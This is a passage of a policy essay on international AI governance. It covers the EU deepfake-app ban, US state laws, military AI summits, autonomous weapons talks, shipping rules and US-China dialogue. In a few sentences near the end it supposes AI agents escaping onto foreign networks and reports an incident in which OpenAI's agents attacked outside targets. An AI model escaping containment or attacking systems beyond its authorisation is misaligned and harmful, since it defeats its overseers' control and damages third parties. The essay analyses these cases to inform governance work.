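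National market surveillance authorities enforce the EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Anonymous operators who run websites from outside Europe may ignore such a fine, so officials also need help from companies that bring users to the apps. On the day the ban began, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop these apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). If Apple removed an app from its store worldwide, people outside the EU would benefit too, but Apple could instead remove it only in Europe.

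The ban took effect before the Commission had finished its guidelines, which are still a draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until they are finished, each provider has to work out for itself which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The same lack of detail was the main argument for postponing the high-risk duties. Legislators accepted that argument for hiring software but not for nudification apps, presumably because they thought protecting victims justified a few months of legal uncertainty for image generators.

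### American states and the threat of federal override

The United States has no general federal law on AI, and more than 28 states had passed some kind of AI legislation by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all. The federal government can override these state laws, whereas no higher level of government can override the AI Act.

Colorado's law is the US law most similar to the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, with reservations. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. In August 2025, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, which gave opponents another full legislative session to seek changes.

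As in Europe, legislators passed broad duties covering thousands of ordinary businesses and then postponed them before they applied. The nudification ban and California's SB 53, which covers only frontier developers, both started on time. A broad law is more likely to be delayed because it gives more firms a reason to lobby against it and leaves officials with more details to settle. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a legislature with limited time should doubt its most ambitious timetable.

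Opponents of state laws have also tried to block them at the federal level. President Trump's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, as CEPA's *The Washington Effect* recounts. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, threatened some states' broadband funding, and criticised Colorado's law by name.

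An executive order cannot override a state law. Only Congress or a court can, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. But the threat of lawsuits and lost federal money can still weaken state laws. A legislator in a small state may drop a bill rather than risk either, and nobody will record that decision as an override.

Companies reasonably complain about having to follow dozens of state laws, and a federal law could fix this. Its value would depend on whether Congress replaced the state duties or only removed them. If Congress wrote SB 53's duties into federal law, residents of every state would gain the protection and companies would have one law to follow. The 2025 moratorium offered the states nothing comparable in return, which may help explain why it lost so heavily.

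### Regional bodies that cannot enforce

Few regional organisations have the EU's powers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that EU regulations, unlike other international instruments, automatically bind companies as well as governments, and that people can rely on them directly in national courts. A Portuguese court can apply the AI Act without waiting for Portugal to pass its own version.

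| Instrument | Legal force | What has to happen before a company has a new duty |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide (2024) | None | A member state writes it into national law |
| African Union strategy (2024) | None | A member state writes it into national law |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binds states that ratify it, once it is in force | A ratifying state passes or already has a law covering companies |

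The ASEAN guide helps organisations that want to manage their risks but has no effect on others. The African Union's strategy is aimed mainly at governments, and could help a ministry that is drafting its first AI law. Like summit declarations, neither is legally binding, and both have fewer signatories. But they are more detailed than the summit texts and were written for countries with similar problems, so officials have less to adapt.

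The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but signing it does not bind a state until that state ratifies it. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or address them through other measures, so a government could join while requiring little new of its AI developers.

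The convention is open to countries outside Europe, so it could help turn a regional rule into a global one. It has more legal force than a summit text but a much narrower membership. African states were missing from the negotiations, and Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states that took part, none of them from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. China and India, which both signed the Paris and New Delhi declarations, had no part in writing the convention.

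### What it costs firms to follow different rules

Companies often argue that a patchwork of rules is expensive, but good measurements are scarce, and most published figures cover a single duty. For example, Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Commission estimated that dropping the registration duty for self-declared low-risk systems would save about €100 per firm. Such a trivial saving supports the legislators who kept the duty, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of testing a frontier model for several regulators.

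According to Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, the larger costs would come from writing separate safety reports. A developer preparing a report for the AI Office may have to prepare a different one for every other regulator, because no common format exists. In a hypothetical case, testing a model costs €2 million and writing up the results costs another €300,000 for each regulator.

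| Arrangement for five regulators | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Each accepts the same tests and the same report | €2.3 million |
| Each accepts the same tests but wants its own report | €3.5 million |
| Each wants its own tests and its own report | €11.5 million |

In this invented example, separate paperwork adds about half to the cost, while separate tests multiply it by five. A frontier developer could afford either, but a smaller company might leave a market, so a patchwork of regional rules probably does the most harm to smaller firms, whose systems are the least dangerous.

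Late guidance can lead firms to build differing compliance systems even where the laws are similar. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* (2026) found in September that many of the issues that matter most to providers were still unclear. Schwab and colleagues, citing Christoph, note that firms meanwhile build systems around their own reading of the law, and that these become expensive to merge later.

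Christoph's remedy is a standard summary of each evaluation. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour and which hazards they covered. Regulators could still set different limits on risk, since they would have to agree only on what the summary must contain. That leaves much less to negotiate than a treaty would. A country that wants to build its own testing industry might still refuse, and Christoph accepts that the idea suits importers of AI better.

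Such a format would also change developers' incentives behind the Brussels effect. A developer has little reason to send its European report to other governments while each of them wants something different. If they all accepted one summary, the easiest way to satisfy them would be to write it once. Kenya already belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so its officials could read the summary a developer had prepared for Brussels. They could then ask for further tests only on dangers it left out, such as unsafe behavior in Swahili.

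## What states have managed to agree on, narrow and broad

Supporters of narrow rules expect governments to agree internationally on a small subject, such as a shared format for safety evaluations, more easily than on AI as a whole. Campaigners for a treaty think a binding global text is also achievable. Military AI is a good test of whether narrower subjects are easier to agree on, because it is narrower than AI in general and has its own summits.

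### Three summits on military AI

The first three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) each produced a voluntary text. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. The second took place in Seoul in September 2024, four months after the general AI summit there, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Text | What was new in it | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
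|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Humans stay responsible for decisions made with AI | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | Human control over actions critical to nuclear weapons decisions | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | Practical steps, such as testing, legal reviews and audit trails | 45 | No | No |

In The Hague, governments mainly agreed that they needed to learn more. Supporters of the *Call to Action* (REAIM, 2023) admitted that they could not foresee all the effects of military AI. They promised to work to keep humans accountable and invited states to write national strategies. It is uncertain how many countries endorsed it. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singapore research school, gives more than 50, while the Dutch foreign minister said more than 60 (Hoekstra,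 *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023).

The Seoul text went further on nuclear weapons. Its supporters wanted human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them, as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* records. Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed it, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China refused, mainly because of the nuclear clause, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* explains.

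In A Coruña, governments dropped that clause and focused on practical measures. Under the text published by REAIM (2026), armed forces should test each system for defined uses, review AI-enabled weapons for compliance with international law, keep audit trails and train operators. The text also warns that rapid advances in AI, possibly as far as superintelligence, may outpace methods of checking that military AI is reliable. Much of the wording is soft. States should only "consider" risk assessments before deployment, and would share information about their policies voluntarily, where national security allows.

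Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration on military use of AI on the day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including three states with nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

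### Why support fell

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable going beyond principles to endorse more concrete policies. A promise to behave responsibly commits a defence ministry to very little, but if the ministry promises to keep audit trails, critics can ask for them after a failed strike.

The United States had also changed its position. Under President Biden it helped drive the first two summits and launched its own parallel declaration, but that work stopped when the administration changed in 2025. That October it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. According to Just Security, American officials objected that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". They were objecting to international governance itself, so a narrower text would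 not have satisfied them.

China's reasons are harder to establish. In A Coruña its delegation called for weapons to remain under human control and for the UN to play a role, which sounds compatible with the text it declined to sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who argues that terms such as "responsible use" are vague and that the rules could lock in the West's lead in military technology. This is a journalist's reading, not an official statement. But China declined to sign even though the text omitted the nuclear clause it had objected to in Seoul, so that clause cannot have been its only concern.

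Several delegates from smaller countries told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made their governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, similarly argue that a government unsure of its future relations with the great powers will avoid principles that those powers may oppose. They nevertheless urge middle powers, which started the series, to continue it without waiting for the United States or China. Those countries could still help each other train staff and learn which safeguards work.

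Twice as many countries, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the much broader New Delhi declaration, issued the same month. But it committed them to far less, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much governments have agreed on.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, two months after China rejected the Seoul text, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments then affirmed, in published accounts of the meeting, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

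China's acceptance of the Lima statement is consistent with its refusal of the Seoul clause, because the clause covered much more. Suppose software sorts radar data and warns a general that missiles may be coming. Under the Lima statement, a president must still decide whether to launch. The Seoul clause would also require humans to stay in control of critical steps in producing the warning, which might affect how a country designs its early-warning system.

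This is the best evidence that narrowing a subject can help, since two rivals agreed on a single decision when they could not agree on everything that leads up to it. But they gave up very little, because neither government wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war and the statement provides for no inspections.

Nuclear-armed states have also avoided a multilateral commitment to human control over nuclear use. In 2025, an expert commission set up by the Dutch government recommended a legally binding agreement on such control, but governments left it out of the A Coruña text, as RSIS notes. When Mexico proposed a UN resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

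### Autonomous weapons and the power of one objection

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a narrower subject than military AI. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 that lets its members add protocols on particular weapons.

Support for a new instrument is wide. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for the convention's members to start negotiating one (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. But the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them.

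Three weeks later the convention's members met in Geneva and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). American officials preferred voluntary norms, and Russian officials argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The members instead gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

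The voting rule explains part of this result. In the UN committee, 97% of votes were in favour, excluding abstentions. The UN vehicle forum, which needs four-fifths of the votes to adopt a regulation, could have adopted one with that much support. It could not have made the United States or Russia apply it, but the other members would have had a rule.

States that want a treaty could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Just Security predicted loud calls for this if the convention's members fell short of a full negotiating mandate. But the countries that matter most would probably stay out. In 2017, 122 states used this route to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

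### Ships and reactors

Governments have made steadier progress on merchant shipping. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets safety rules for ships, adopted a code for cargo ships that are remotely controlled or sail themselves. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, such a ship must be as safe as a conventional one. The code sets goals for owners and designers to meet. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from an office ashore.

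The code is voluntary for now, but autonomous ships must still obey a binding treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) summarises the IMO's published timetable for turning the code into law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | IMO committees begin checking which existing rules assume a crew on board |
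| May 2026 | The IMO adopts the voluntary code |
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary code takes effect |
| December 2026 | A working group starts planning how to collect experience with it |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory version continues, perhaps as a new chapter of SOLAS |
| 1 July 2030 | Latest expected date for adopting the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code takes effect |

No AI summit has attached a timetable to its declaration like the one for the code on crewless ships. Shipowners and governments will learn from several years of using the rules before they become binding. The process is slow, with 14 years between the first review and the binding code, but that may be tolerable because few crewless ships are in service.

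The U.S. administration rejected global governance of military AI in Coruña but was willing to help write global rules for cargo ships at the IMO. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes the country as a leader in the IMO's discussions since 2018.

In a smaller example from nuclear power, the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. They advised companies to apply established nuclear safety principles to AI, and to take more care where a failure would have worse consequences or where the system acts with less human involvement. The paper creates no new legal duties, and each regulator still decides what to license. The same three countries had started the shared principles for medical AI in a similar way.

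### Narrow subjects, low stakes or an existing body

Every case below is narrower than AI in general, yet the results range from binding law to one sentence.

| Subject | What governments would give up | Existing treaty body | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Little, and their carmakers gain markets | Yes, with majority voting | Binding regulation, due in 2027 |
| Autonomous ships | Little | Yes | Voluntary code, binding version planned for 2032 |
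| AI in nuclear plants | Almost nothing | Not used | Joint paper by three regulators |
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | Little | None | Matching statements by two states |
| Military AI in general | Some freedom to use new weapons | None | Voluntary text with shrinking support |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that armies already want | Yes, but any member can block | Two years of drafting |

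An existing treaty body doesn't guarantee agreement either. The weapons convention has one, and its members still haven't agreed. The successes and failures differ most in how much governments would have to give up, which is separate from how dangerous the subject is. A nuclear war would kill far more people than a collision between cargo ships, but a president gives up almost nothing by promising not to let a machine start such a war.

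A treaty body seems to matter more after governments agree than before. Officials in the vehicle forum and the IMO could attach new rules to treaties that already bind their members. The nuclear regulators issued only advice, and the REAIM governments have no treaty to attach rules to.

Six cases are a small sample, and it would be circular to conclude that a subject had low stakes because governments agreed on it. The American record helps a little with this problem. The United States endorsed two texts on military AI and rejected the third, although the subject had not become any broader. Its government had come to value freedom of action more, which shows that a government's willingness to accept a rule can change quickly even if the rule does not.

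A limit on dangerous abilities in frontier models might be as short as the Lima statement, but it could require the United States or China to give up part of a commercial and military lead. A duty to warn each other about incidents would require a much smaller sacrifice. Governments are therefore likely to agree to exchange information long before they agree on limits.

### All 193 countries in one forum

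The chances of a binding global text depend first on what governments do when they all meet. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparation for the Dialogue and the mixed reactions among people who followed it.

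More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. Governments were the only group that ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments would write any treaty, so a text that most of them wanted might look more like the New Delhi declaration, with its emphasis on access, than like a ban on dangerous models.

In a later discussion, some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for countries in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit, and has no mandate to meet after that.

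Its scientific panel has a longer mandate, of three years. The panel's first report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so two countries hold about 90% of the capacity that a treaty might have to control. The report also finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel's leaders made no policy recommendations because they feared making the evidence look political.

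China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. The agreement is more formal than a summit declaration, but its signatories include no Western countries and few African ones. Participants in the discussion described by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was for show and lacked clear commitments. Its stated purpose is to help countries co-operate on innovation, so it might do little to restrain dangerous models even if it succeeds.

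In June, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. Some participants feared that this group and China's would split discussion of AI governance into two camps. Countries that depend on one power for chips and the other for cheap models would then find it harder to support a common text.

A binding treaty that covers AI in general and includes both leading powers is out of reach for now because the American government opposes one in principle. The November conference on autonomous weapons supports this judgement. Governments there had a much narrower subject, a treaty to build on and ten years of preparation, but still could not agree to negotiate binding rules.

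### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

In July, participants in the same discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first co-operated on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. An agreement between the two countries would not need a vote in Geneva.

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could be useful even without any agreed limits. If an American company's AI agents escaped onto Chinese networks, a prompt call could help Chinese engineers contain them and might stop officials in Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. For that to work, both sides have to decide who answers calls, which events to report and how quickly.

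Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ.

| Source | What the leaders are supposed to have agreed |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary, with no details |
| China's account | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI |

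Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military promise Bessent described. That promise would be the most important of the three because it goes well beyond nuclear weapons. It is also the easiest to dispute, since either government can deny having made it or interpret it to suit itself. For example, a government could say that an officer who approves a list of 50 targets in a minute has taken part in the decision, though most people would want more involvement than that.

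China's phrase is similarly open to interpretation. It could refer to weapons, frontier models or a general principle that few governments would reject. After Lima, by contrast, both sides published nearly the same sentence about the same decision, so anyone can now cite it to either of them. That is a modest advantage, but more than the Shenzhen talks have provided.

### Agreement after a crisis

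If governments will not accept limits in advance, they may accept them after something goes wrong. Chatham House warns that a global AI crisis may come before effective international governance does, and wants supporters of such governance to prepare for one. The crisis could be as minor as a nuisance computer virus or as serious as a biological weapon.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht makes the stronger claim that states will reach serious agreements only in reaction to events, and gives three reasons to expect preventive agreements to fail.

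1. **Incentives.** The United States can change how its companies develop AI through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Checking compliance might also mean showing rivals secrets about the most valuable models.
2. **Beliefs.** Governments disagree about how important AI will be, and therefore about what they would trade for an agreement.
3. **Timing.** AI changes during the years that a treaty takes. Diplomats might settle a bargain about jobs and copyright, only for their leaders to reopen it once they see AI as a military matter.

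Leicht expects leaders to act when misuse becomes intolerable, when dangerous systems spread to hostile groups, or when an arms race grows too expensive. The resulting agreements would be narrow and hurried. Precedents include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships after the First World War had left Britain unable to afford a race, and the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme.

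Neither precedent involves a sudden disaster. Britain's finances had been under strain for years, and Iran had no bomb when negotiators reached the deal after about two years of talks. Leicht accepts that the Iran deal was preventive but counts it as reactive because the danger of nuclear weapons was already plain. Under a definition that broad, almost any treaty follows a crisis. The rules for driverless cars and autonomous ships also show that governments can agree in advance when they give up little. The thesis is most convincing for limits that would take an advantage away from powerful states.

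Recent events fit this pattern only loosely. The US and Chinese governments announced their incident channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, but the timing does not prove that the attack prompted it. The attack did little damage, and the channel is only a way for the two governments to talk.

Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan if the crisis turns out to be an engineered pandemic. A disaster could also make co-operation harder, especially if each government blamed the other's companies. Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles as an example of how badly a rushed settlement can turn out. Angry leaders wrote it after the First World War with little regard for expert advice.

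This is why Leicht and Chatham House both want preparation to start now. Leicht recommends keeping "in the drawer" proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting at two in the morning. Each proposal should be short, use the ordinary language of security or labour policy, and still work if leaders accept only part of it. Officials in countries that often host negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, should understand AI well enough to help.

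The ozone treaties show how much such preparation can achieve. Governments signed the first one two months before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so they already had a forum for agreeing on limits two years later. The EU's ban on nudification apps followed a scandal even faster, because legislators were already considering a suitable bill.

For frontier AI, the most useful draft would probably be the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and never delivered. If experts finished the thresholds for biological weapons and loss of human control, leaders meeting after an attack could start by amending a number in the draft. They would also need a list of the developers covered and a way to check their compliance, neither of which can be prepared during a crisis meeting.
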